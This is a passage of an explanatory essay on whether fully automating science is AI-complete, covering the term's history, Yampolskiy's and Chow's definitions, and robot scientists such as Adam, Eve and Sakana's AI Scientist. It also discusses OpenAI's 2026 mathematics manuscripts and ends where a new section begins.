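# How the meaning of "fully automating science" decides whether it is AI-complete

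## What does it mean to say that automating science is AI-complete?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a problem AI-complete when solving it would amount to building a machine with human-level general intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one system or a set of systems to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", which is precisely defined in theoretical computer science, but it has mostly been used loosely. Since the 1980s, people have applied it to vision, translation, conversation and writing great novels. Saying that automating science is AI-complete means that nobody could fully automate science without also producing AGI.

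Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as science. A yeast geneticist might think it false because by science she means research, the cycle of asking a question, forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, analysing the result and revising the hypothesis. Robot scientists have already completed that cycle in her field, though they couldn't do everyday tasks such as ordering lunch. A university department head might think the claim obviously true because by science he means the profession, which includes writing grant applications, talking to a doctoral student who wants to quit, settling which colleague gets the microscope and answering a journalist on deadline. A machine that could do all of that could do most people's work. The two agree that robots have found out what certain genes do and that no robot could persuade the student to stay, so they disagree only about what the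 word "science" means.

### How the term arose

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, however long it takes to find one. One problem reduces to another if every instance of the first can be quickly rewritten as an instance of the second, so that solving the rewritten instance solves the original. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP to which every other problem in NP reduces. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 familiar problems are NP-complete, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all.

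The analogy suggests that anyone who could solve one of the hard problems of AI could solve all the others. Erik Mueller drew that conclusion in *Daydreaming and Computation*, his 1987 dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem.

The term reached a wider public through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond, which added it in 1991. According to the entry, solving an *AI-complete* problem "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", which means building a human-level intelligence. The entry then adds "in other words, just too hard", which changes the meaning. Forecasting the weather on a given day next year is too hard for anyone, but it doesn't follow that doing so would require human-level intelligence. The entry's examples were seeing and using language as well as a human. Both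 looked like separate modules, but every attempt at them had failed because of the amount of background knowledge they seemed to need. Raymond kept this wording in the 1996 and 2003 editions, changing only the year up to which all attempts had failed.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1992 article that he later revised, Stuart Shapiro, an AI researcher at Buffalo who edited the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, counted an area of AI as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He thought natural language qualified because virtually all human knowledge has been or could be put into words, and because a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand them. Problem solving qualified because any task in AI can be seen as a problem to solve. Knowledge representation and reasoning (storing what a system knows and drawing conclusions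 from it) qualified because, in his view, the two together are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Robotics qualified because a robot has to cope with new circumstances, so it must solve problems and learn.

These arguments depend a lot on how broadly Shapiro defines each area. He acknowledges this for vision, which he considers AI-complete if we take "interpreting" an image "broadly enough". Interpreting a wedding photograph broadly could include explaining who is unhappy and why, while interpreting it narrowly could mean only counting the people and identifying the cake.

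Shapiro's argument about learning comes nearest to science. In the revised article, he says learning ranges from rote memorisation to "the design and analysis of experiments" and covers all subject areas. He concludes that learning is AI-complete because the ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence. This conclusion depends on learning covering all subject areas. It does not follow for a machine that designs and analyses experiments only in, say, enzyme chemistry.

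### The human oracle

Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to define "AI-complete" as precisely as "NP-complete", the term it is modeled on. The definition uses an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary box that answers every question of a certain kind by unspecified means. Yampolskiy's oracle has people inside. It takes in a string of text, returns another, and can compute whatever any human mind can compute. He calls this version HumanBest and also describes HumanAverage, which returns the average decision of all human minds. An "AI problem" is then any problem that the human oracle can solve.

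A problem C is AI-complete, on his definition, if it meets two conditions:

1. C is an AI problem, so humans can solve it.
2. Every AI problem reduces to C by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means, roughly, that the rewriting must itself be quick.

A problem H is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. H is then at least as hard as any problem humans can solve, and humans may be unable to solve H.

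Yampolskiy needed one AI-complete problem to start from, and he chose the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a human. Humans can do what the test requires, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second because any problem the human oracle solves has an input string and an output string, so the judge can send the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. The proof assumes that the judge may ask anything and that the machine has to answer as well as the human oracle would.

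From there he can ask of any other problem whether a Turing-test conversation fits inside it. Question answering passes. Whatever the judge writes, one can turn it into a question for a perfect question-answering system and send back the system's reply. Yampolskiy adds a proviso, which is that a question must be able to carry information from earlier ones. If each question has to stand alone, then the problem is much easier, and he points to IBM's Watson, the machine that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

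Chess is not AI-complete, because a chess position cannot encode a conversation. A board has 64 squares, and each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries at most 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, about thirty characters of ordinary text. The answer, a single move, carries far less. A judge could not use a position to ask the candidate what she thought of the last film she saw. Consulting the chess program many times would not help, since whoever chose the positions and interpreted the moves would be doing all the understanding.

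Research in one field looks more like chess than like question answering. The geneticist's robot takes in strains, genes and growth curves and outputs hypotheses about which gene does what, so the film question can't be given to it as input either.

Science as a whole is harder to classify, and Yampolskiy's discussion of programming shows one reason why. A perfect programmer could pass the Turing test by writing a program that replies to the judge as an average human would. But people can also set programming tasks that no human is known to be able to do, so programming fails the first condition, and he calls it AI-hard. The same goes for science if "automating science" means answering every scientific question, because nobody knows whether humans could ever answer them all. If it means doing science as well as human scientists do, the first condition holds more or less by definition.

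Even then, Yampolskiy's definition fits science imperfectly. Its human oracle takes in and returns text, whereas a chemist's experiments reveal things that no one knew before. The definition can cover at most the part of science that people do by thinking.

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, had earlier proposed a more flexible model, on which Yampolskiy drew. In it, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can call on a human for help. In variants of the model, the human takes time to answer, is right only with some probability, or works better for pay. One can then classify a problem by how much of the work the human and the machine each do. This is arguably more useful for science, because it measures how much human work remains instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Neither a laboratory that needs one hour of human judgement a week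 nor one that needs forty is fully automated, but the first is closer.

### The missing reductions

Karp's successors have proved many problems NP-complete, but the literature on AI-completeness contains very few reductions, Yampolskiy's among them. In a 2007 discussion of the term on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, wrote that he found the notion worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete" (McCarthy 2007, *AI-completeness*). His own candidate was deciding whether a given sentence of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, is valid. Anyone who could do that, and could also find the objects that true statements assert to exist, could solve every problem that the language can express. However, no algorithm decides validity in general. Shipman (2007) replied that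 the problem looks AI-hard, but that it could be AI-complete only if human minds can compute things that machines cannot.

KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a sharper version of the complaint. A participant, devi, observed that talk of reductions makes AI-completeness sound technical, but that nobody had described how to turn an AI with perfect command of language into one that proves theorems. Devi had mostly seen people argue that a problem is very hard and AI is very hard, so they must be the same problem. That is a tolerable rule of thumb, but it is only as reliable as our judgments of what is hard, which have often been wrong.

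Another participant, mvp9, replied that language reaches into every part of human thought, so one cannot master it in isolation. But mvp9 also conceded that language understanding is AI-complete only "in a rather trivial sense", since a machine that matches a competent speaker needs most of a competent human's other abilities. The department head's argument about science is similar, because he concludes that the job requires most of a competent human's abilities after including them in the job description.

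*What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of working notes, makes the best case that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete. Imagine a program that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Even if it must understand the mathematics to do this, it can only turn text in one language into the same text in another. A user cannot ask it questions, and it does not prove theorems, conjecture new ones or invent definitions. Further training might make its understanding usable for other tasks, but somebody would have to show this case by case.

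The argument seems right about finished systems, but it is less convincing against a weaker notion of AI-completeness that the mathematician Timothy Chow had proposed on the same mailing list in *AI-completeness* (Chow, 2007). Chow calls a problem AI-complete if the methods used to build a solver for it could also be used to build a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence. The translator may be useless for proving theorems, as long as the people who built it now know how to build a theorem prover. Noughts and crosses is not AI-complete by this standard, since we know how to make a perfect player and that knowledge doesn't help us with other problems. Chow accepted for the sake of argument that producing "first-rate, original mathematics" is AI-complete. He doubted that chess and Go are, and conjectured that no two-player strategy game that humans can play is AI-complete.

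Chow later suggested that the plausible candidates may all be tasks at which people excel only over many years and in large groups. His examples of work that takes years were great novels and first-rate mathematics, and he added large groups when considering harder problems such as McCarthy's. Most science needs both many years and large groups. Yampolskiy's oracle reproduces the abilities of individual minds, so it doesn't obviously cover what ten thousand people find out over thirty years by correcting one another.

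One might write out a reduction to science by borrowing the trick with the perfect programmer and asking the automated scientist what an average person would reply to a given remark. This is an empirical question about human behaviour, so a machine whose science had succeeded completely, psychology included, should be able to answer it and pass the Turing test. Human psychologists, however, cannot derive a good reply from psychological theory. They can give one only because they are people, so a machine that merely matched their science could not do the same. The reduction is therefore incomplete for science as humans practise it.

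### Equivalence, necessity and timing

Devi remarked in 2014 that "AI-complete" covers both the problems that programmers will not solve before machines reach general intelligence and the problems whose solutions they could easily turn into a general intelligence. These need not be the same problems. Drawing the distinction more finely gives three separate claims that people make when they call the automation of science AI-complete.

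The equivalence claim is that automated science would be general intelligence, so having either would mean having the other. Mueller, Shapiro and Yampolskiy all use "AI-complete" in this sense, as does the online forum LessWrong, whose reference page defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "is equivalent to creating Artificial General Intelligence". According to the same page, though, most people use the term to convey how difficult a problem is. The necessity claim is weaker: science cannot be automated without general intelligence, but general intelligence might not be enough. The Jargon File's "presupposes" expresses this claim. The timing claim is a forecast that automated science will not come before general intelligence.

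The equivalence claim implies the necessity claim, which implies the timing claim, but the reverse implications don't hold. General intelligence could easily come first for practical reasons, perhaps because laboratories are slow to equip and chat programs sell well. The timing claim would then be true, but the necessity claim might still be false.

The equivalence also requires that general intelligence be enough to do science, which people tend to overlook. Most adults have general intelligence but could not run a particle physics experiment. If the standard for general intelligence is HumanAverage, a machine could meet it and be no use in a laboratory. If the standard is HumanBest, a machine that meets it can by definition do the thinking of the best physicists. People who assert the equivalence need the higher standard, and they do not always say so.

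Different evidence bears on each claim. To refute necessity, one would have to point to a system that automates science without being generally intelligent, or show how to build one. A forecast about timing can fail only when the event happens. Equivalence fails if either half does. Defenders of all three claims can also use the same reply to an apparent counterexample. If a thousand narrow programs together did all of science, a defender could say that together they were a general intelligence, because the definition allows for a set of systems. Whether that reply is fair depends on what else the programs could do. If they covered every laboratory skill but could neither negotiate a lease nor raise a child's reading age, the reply would fail, because they would not meet the definition's standard of doing nearly all cognitive tasks.

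### What became of the problems people called AI-complete

Computers have since become very good at several problems once listed as AI-complete, which is a reason to treat such claims with caution.

Vision proved to be several separate problems. By 2015 image classifiers made fewer errors than a human annotator on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they could do nothing else. The notes on machine learning oracles point out that even a perfect classifier would not necessarily be able to pick out the separate objects in a picture, and that a program that could do so for still pictures might lose track of the objects in a film. Shapiro's proviso turned out to matter, because narrow interpretation needed no general intelligence, while what is called broad interpretation, the kind that finds the unhappy guest, is a different problem.

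Translation is the more interesting case. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, proposed that a computer had probably "achieved AI-completeness" if a panel of fluent and erudite judges scored its translations of arbitrary texts as highly as a top human translator's. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how it continues, now translate a great deal very well. This does not necessarily refute the claim that translation is AI-complete, because the methods behind these models have proved useful for other tasks. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network inside the models, in a 2017 paper and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Models with the same design now hold conversations, summarise text and write programs. By Yampolskiy's definition, this does not show that translation is AI-complete,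 since the 2017 translator could only translate. By Chow's, it is some of the best evidence so far for AI-completeness, because the methods carried over to quite different tasks. How far they carry over is still disputed, so this is not proof that translation was AI-complete even in Chow's sense.

The mailing list also has an early example of how people react to a solution of the wrong kind. Harris (2007) had read of a neural network that predicted the takings of films from their plots better than people could. He remarked that it seemed "like cheating" to accept a very large neural network as the solution to an AI-complete problem. The solutions that later arrived were very large neural networks. Shapiro had noticed the general pattern earlier, that people stop counting a task as AI once programmers have solved it. His example was symbolic integration, which was an AI project when James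 Slagle's program SAINT first did it at the level of a freshman, and which is now ordinary software. Luis von Ahn and his colleagues, who worked on the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, built the pattern into a definition. They call an AI problem hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that it is hard, so a problem loses that status once someone writes a program that solves it.

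Shipman called the Turing test "practically the definition of AI-complete," and Yampolskiy made it the foundation of his theory. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled trial of it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, got 56%. For comparison, ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, got 23%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o without the character instructions got 21%. These low scores show that the judges could often spot a machine and were not guessing.

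Anyone who believes that passing the Turing test is equivalent to having general intelligence must now accept either that GPT-4.5 was a general intelligence in the spring of 2025 or that the test it passed was not AI-complete. I think the better answer is hard to state without weakening the equivalence claim.

 

Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete needs a judge who may pose any problem that any human can solve, and a machine that solves it. A five-minute chat with a volunteer, much of it small talk, falls far short of that. Someone who believes that passing the test is equivalent to having human-level AI can still defend this for an unlimited test, in which an expert judge takes a month and asks for a proof or a legal brief. But passing the unlimited test means showing nearly every human ability one after another, so the equivalence then holds because of how the test is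 defined.

Vision, translation and the Turing test each have a limited version and an unlimited one. Machines passed the limited versions without anyone having to settle whether they were generally intelligent. The unlimited versions remain close to general intelligence because they require so much of it. In each case, people mostly distinguished the two versions after machines could already do the limited one. Anyone who now says that science is AI-complete can do better by saying in advance which version they mean.

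### Three readings of "science", and the word "fully"

On the research-function reading, "science" means the cycle of question, hypothesis, experiment, analysis and revision, which is how the geneticist uses the word. Researchers now use "AI scientist" to mean a system that links these steps with some stated degree of autonomy.

On the whole-enterprise reading, "science" means everything that scientists and their institutions do, including grants, mentoring, management and talking to the public.

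The needed-activities reading lies between them. Here "science" means only the activities whose absence would stop or slow scientific progress, no matter who or what does them. Peer review might count, but faculty parties probably don't. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and philanthropist who works on AI risk, defines automated science roughly this way.

"Fully" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a system does every step from the question to the revised hypothesis without human help. It can mean that the system works in every field, from particle physics to anthropology. Or it can mean that no human takes part at all, even to choose the goals, check the results, pay for the reagents or repair the pipetting arm. A system can be fully automated in one of these senses but not the others. The yeast robot may do every step in a single field while a technician refills its trays. A language model may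 help in every field but leave the bench work to people. A machine may run the same blood test all night with no human nearby, but it isn't doing research.

The meaning of the claim depends on how these choices are combined. "Every step" on the research-function reading, in one field, describes machines of a kind that already exist, and it would be strange to call that AI-complete. "No human at all" on the whole-enterprise reading requires a machine to supervise doctoral students, but also requires that there be no human doctoral students, so this combination seems not quite coherent as it stands. Most serious disagreement is about the combinations in between, especially research in every field, where the machine must also decide which questions are worth asking.

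## Can a system without general intelligence do research in one field?

A robot called Adam did research on yeast genes in the 2000s. It formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results, but it could not process a sentence of English. If "science" means research and one field is enough, then automating science is not AI-complete. Adam is the best example because its builders published its work in unusual detail, so outsiders can see how much of the research the machine did and how much people had done beforehand.

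### How Adam looked for genes

The computer scientist Ross King led the group at Aberystwyth University in Wales that built Adam. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam's work on baker's yeast. Biologists know that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast, so some enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) must be at work, but they do not always know which gene holds the instructions for making it. They call such enzymes orphans, and Adam's task was to find the genes for them.

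The work started from knowledge that people had written out in logic. The team described yeast's chemistry in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning, as a network of about 800 compounds and 1,200 genes. Each compound is a point in the network, and each enzyme is a link from one compound to another. The program can remove a link and check whether a path still runs from the nutrients to the compounds the cell needs. If none does, yeast without that enzyme should grow badly. The team also gave Adam a database of genes from many organisms, as it stood in October 2006.

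To form a hypothesis, the software took an orphan enzyme, looked up genes that make the same type of enzyme in other organisms, and searched yeast for the genes most similar to them. A yeast gene that closely resembles a rat gene probably descends from the same ancestor and may do the same job. Logicians call this abduction, inferring a fact that would explain what one already knows. For one enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid, the database held a single gene, from the rat, and the search found three yeast genes resembling it. This gave Adam three hypotheses about that enzyme, and more than one could be true.

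Each hypothesis implied a prediction about growth. If a gene makes the lysine enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond differently from ordinary yeast when its food contains extra lysine or a compound close to lysine in the network. The software picked compounds within two reactions of the enzyme and kept the three that the laboratory had in stock. It then planned the trays, each with 96 small wells. Ordinary yeast and the altered strain each grew with and without the added compound, so each combination filled 24 wells. The software spread the combinations across the tray so that, for example, a warm corner would not favour one of them.

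Robotic arms and liquid handlers prepared the trays, and Adam could start more than a thousand new experiments a day. Yeast clouds the liquid as it grows, so plate readers tracked growth by measuring the cloudiness of each well about every half hour for up to five days. A technician refilled the supplies and took out the waste. The investigation produced 6,657,024 measurements, forming 26,495 growth curves.

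Software then extracted measurements such as the growth rate from each curve and trained a classifier to distinguish the altered strain's response from that of ordinary yeast. To test whether the classifier's accuracy could be due to chance, the software shuffled the labels many times and counted how often the results with shuffled labels were at least as good.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the last step of Adam's cycle as revising the probabilities of the hypotheses. But the probabilities that King's group published for the orphan enzymes estimate how often chance alone would make the strains look so different, not how likely a hypothesis is to be true.

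The full cycle, in which each result helps to decide the next experiment, is easier to see in an older task. King and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, used a partly automated prototype to rediscover a piece of yeast chemistry already known to biologists. There were only 360 possible experiments, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. The selection rule, outlined in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *metabolic robot*, was to work out what each surviving hypothesis predicted for each candidate experiment, run the experiment that minimized the expected total cost of narrowing the hypotheses to one, and repeat until only one was left. This rule matched human performance. Always running the cheapest experiment cost three times as much, and choosing at random cost a hundred times as much.

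According to the 2009 paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam later repeated the task without the human steps and got slightly better results. The clearest evidence that it could run the whole cycle therefore comes from a problem whose answer people already knew, and its new discoveries come from its work on the orphan enzymes.

### What Adam found

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve were new and passed the usual statistical threshold (P < 0.05). The team found strong evidence for six others already in the literature. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. King and colleagues count these six hypotheses as a check on the method, though Adam's own evidence for one was weak. Of the remaining two hypotheses, one was probably wrong and the other fell short of the threshold.

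Growth is indirect evidence of what a gene does. To test Adam's conclusions more directly, the team purified the proteins that the three lysine genes make and tested them in a test tube. All three did what the robot had predicted, but one of the genes was among the six that biologists already knew about. The team had therefore directly tested two of the twelve new findings in the 2009 paper, and the other ten relied on growth curves.

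These results are modest, as King and colleagues admit. They also considered an old objection, which they trace to Ada Lovelace, that a computer can only do what people know how to order it to do. On this view, the discoveries were already implicit in the way the team set up the problem. They answered that the knowledge was still not trivial, because the lysine genes shed light on a 50-year-old puzzle. This seems right, since people often don't see the consequences of what they know, and much human research consists of working them out.

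### Why Adam is not generally intelligent

By Yampolskiy's definition, a problem is AI-complete only if one can rewrite every problem that humans can solve as an instance of it. Adam's problem is far too small for that. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes et al., 2010) describes two forms of hypothesis that Adam uses. One pairs a gene with a type of enzyme, and the other pairs a compound with a strain whose growth it should affect. With 1,200 genes and 13 enzymes, there are 15,600 possible gene-enzyme pairs, so picking one conveys about 14 bits, or less than two characters of ordinary text. A judge in a Turing test could not put an arbitrary question to Adam in this form, and Adam could not answer one by reporting whether the evidence supports a gene.

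Adam would not answer the film question even if someone spelled it out in an invented network of compounds and enzymes. Its full input, the network and database, is much larger than one hypothesis, but the software would still only look for enzymes without genes and propose candidate genes for them. Someone could replace the software, since Prolog can express any program, but the judge would then be talking to a different machine.

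So the equivalence and necessity claims both fail for research in one field, because a system can do that research without being generally intelligent. The timing claim fails because Adam came before general AI. The possibility that many narrow programs might together amount to a general intelligence doesn't change this, since Adam is a single narrow system.

### Eve, and what counts as an AI Scientist

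King's group built a second robot, Eve, to look for drugs (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*). Eve first tests a random part of its library of compounds with an assay, an experiment that estimates whether a compound is likely to treat a disease. It retests the promising compounds at several concentrations to remove false alarms. Then it fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It uses the formula to choose 64 more compounds, tests them, and fits the formula again. It favours compounds with high predicted activity and compounds whose activity is very uncertain, because testing only the first kind would add little information.

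People designed the assays. For malaria, they gave one strain of yeast the parasite's version of an enzyme, another strain the version from drug-resistant parasites, and a third the human version. A good compound slows the growth of the strains with parasite enzymes but not the strain with the human enzyme. One such compound was TNP-470, which researchers had already investigated as a cancer drug. The enzyme from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* was 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human enzyme. However, the search for new uses of known drugs ran only Eve's screening and confirmation stages, so the learning stage, which most resembles a scientist's judgment, played no part in this result.

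Adam tested statements that would explain something, for example that a certain gene makes a certain enzyme. Eve's formula predicts which compounds will work without explaining why. King therefore treats Adam as the ancestor of what he calls AI Scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. They are two of the four classes into which he sorts AI systems for science:

| Class | What the system does | Example |
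|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Helps with single activities, such as searching the literature or predicting, under close human direction | AlphaFold |
| Agentic scientific system | Plans and runs research with many steps on a computer | Sakana AI's The AI Scientist |
| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain | Eve |
| AI Scientist | Links knowledge, hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and revision, with a stated degree of autonomy | Adam |

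Later in the survey, King lists the classes again, replacing assistants with "predictive scientific AI", where he puts AlphaFold. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its database covers more than 200 million proteins, so it has surely done more for biology than Adam's twelve genes. But people chose the problem, the form of the input and output, the training data and the measure of success. The program doesn't determine which proteins matter, propose explanations, design experiments or revise an explanation when an experiment contradicts it.

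Each shape AlphaFold predicts is a hypothesis, but researchers test and revise it in their own laboratories. By King's definition, any break in the loop turns the system back into a tool. That definition suits the robot he built, but it is a sensible one to use here. If AlphaFold counted as automated research, then so might a pocket calculator that a physicist finds useful, and the claim that science is AI-complete would be false for an uninteresting reason.

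### Restricted problems and an honest nature

King gives a general argument for why machines should be good at science. He says science is abstract, like chess and Go, and its problems are restricted in scope. The restricted scope helps because AI systems have traditionally struggled to work out what knowledge is relevant to a problem. Planning a dinner party may require knowing about anything from allergies to train strikes, whereas a program working on a yeast enzyme mainly needs knowledge about yeast. King adds that although measurements may be noisy and theories incomplete, the physical world does not try to deceive experimenters, as opponents in business, politics and war often do.

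Scientists learn most of what they know from one another rather than directly from nature, and colleagues exaggerate, a few invent data, and honest papers contain mistakes. Adam ran into honest mistakes. Its database left out what biologists already knew about six of the genes, and Sparkes and colleagues found that some of the published descriptions of genes were wrong. One of the three lysine genes had been labeled as an unrelated enzyme until other researchers corrected it.

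Adam coped with this because it could test its hypotheses on yeast. The gaps in the database made its findings less novel but did not make its conclusions about those six genes false. A machine is protected in this way only if it can run the decisive experiment itself. Nobody can quickly rerun a thirty-year medical study to check a colleague's figures, and the people whom psychologists study can lie. King seems to accept that it is not enough that nature does not deceive researchers, because the AI Scientist he proposes would check citations and data quality and would include separate programs to criticise and verify its conclusions. Deciding whom to believe takes the kind of broad knowledge that Adam did not need.

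Restricting the problem can also exclude the right answer. Adam concluded that a gene called YIL033C makes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All eleven compounds that the model picked out affected the altered strain, which looked like excellent evidence. But biologists had good evidence that the gene makes part of a regulator, a protein that controls enzymes, and losing the gene might produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast contained no regulators, so the robot could not have formed this hypothesis. The gene may do both jobs, but people had to read the literature to notice the problem.

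### Sakana's AI Scientist

Systems built on large language models can take on a wider range of problems than Adam could. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Sakana AI built with academic partners. It does research in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. People give it a research direction and a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then proposes ideas, rates each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to rule out ideas too close to existing work.

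Next, a coding assistant plans experiments, edits the program and runs it, trying again up to four times if the code fails. It takes notes on the results and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. The system then writes a conference paper section by section, searches for references, and passes the paper to a language model that reviews it. Lu and colleagues used the system in three areas of machine learning, for less than $15 per paper.

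"The AI Scientist: Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery" reports that some of the system's papers scored above the acceptance threshold of a top conference, but the scores came from an automated reviewer. The researchers tested this reviewer on 500 real conference submissions whose outcomes they knew. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 65%, against 66% for human reviewers and 50% for guessing. It also accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, against 17% for the humans. A favourable score from it is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good, though human scores are not very strong evidence either.

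Human reviewers judged papers from the next version, which no longer needed a starting program written by people. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, report that they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored highly enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as agreed. This is better evidence than the automated scores, but only one of the three papers scored highly enough, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

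Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version of Sakana's AI Scientist in 2025. They found that coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail and that it rated some well-known techniques as novel. King objects that its findings are mostly incremental and stay close to the initial code. By his definition, it is not an AI Scientist, despite its name, because it works only in software. This objection seems a little harsh for machine learning, where nearly all experiments are done in software, but it would be decisive in yeast genetics.

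Sakana's system is also a less clear counterexample to AI-completeness than Adam, whose results can't be explained by general intelligence. The language model inside Sakana's system can hold a conversation about films, so someone who thinks research requires general intelligence could say that the system does research badly because its general intelligence is still poor, and that it will improve as models become more general.

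### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

The same problem arises with a much more impressive example, the 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that it judged significant, in 372 groups of related papers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From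 An Unreleased Model*.

Checking of the proofs has only begun. OpenAI released many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and says the others may contain errors. People still have to judge whether the formal statement in a Lean proof is the one mathematicians cared about. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

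A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the 722 released. The share with errors could be much higher, since few people are likely to have read more than a handful closely.

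Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read, which slows checking. In an article for The Conversation, Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on a problem that had long interested him and found it so unclear that he would have immediately rejected it for a journal. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* (2026) reported her account in Russian. An unclear proof may still be correct, but other mathematicians can't build on it until someone understands it.

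If most of the results hold up, they would show that a machine can solve open problems across much of mathematics in a few hours each, which goes far beyond anything Adam did. But they would not show that it can do so without general intelligence. OpenAI calls the system a frontier model, a term for the most capable models of the day, which are mostly general-purpose. People who think mathematics is AI-complete could count the results as evidence for their view. The model also did not choose its questions, since OpenAI gave it the 4,000 problems.

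### What people supplied

In each of these cases, people did a lot of the work before the machine started and after it finished:

| System | Goal that people set | What people provided | How people checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Find the genes for orphan enzymes in yeast | Logical model, gene database, yeast strains, compounds, robots, software | Enzyme tests by hand, literature search |
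| Eve | Find compounds that act on parasites' enzymes and spare the human ones | Engineered yeast strains, compound library, robots, software | Further enzyme tests |
| Sakana's first system | Explore an area of machine learning | Starting program, paper template, language models | Close reading of selected papers; independent tests |
| OpenAI's model | Solve about 4,000 given problems | Fixed procedure, computing power, selection of results to publish | Lean proofs for many results; outside mathematicians |

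Adam's builders chose its field and goal. They chose orphan enzymes because new knowledge was most likely to turn up there, and people often have this sort of judgment in mind when they call a scientist good. Two biologists, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped build the model of yeast and settled the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions, as the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* reports. Afterwards they worked out why human scientists had missed the genes. Adam could work by itself for a few days, but King and colleagues advised keeping a technician nearby.

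King grades the autonomy of scientific systems from 0 to 5. Adam fits level 3, at which the machine runs the whole loop but people define the question and the set of possible experiments. A machine at this level still seems to do research, as do the many doctoral students who receive a question, a method and a laboratory from their supervisor. Unlike Adam, most of those students could go on to do something else.

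Adam is therefore a counterexample to the claim that research in every field, however narrow, requires general intelligence. Research in all fields taken together might still require it. Other single fields may also be harder to automate, because yeast genetics has unusual advantages that a field like archaeology lacks. Biologists had already put much of what they know about yeast into databases, yeast grows quickly, and a machine can measure its growth by shining light through it.

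People who understood yeast, logic and robotics decided which facts and hypotheses Adam could represent, and when they left out the regulators, Adam could not correct the omission. Someone who believes that science is AI-complete can therefore accept everything that Adam did and still argue that building an Adam for every other field would require general intelligence.

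## Is general intelligence needed to do research in every field and choose the questions?

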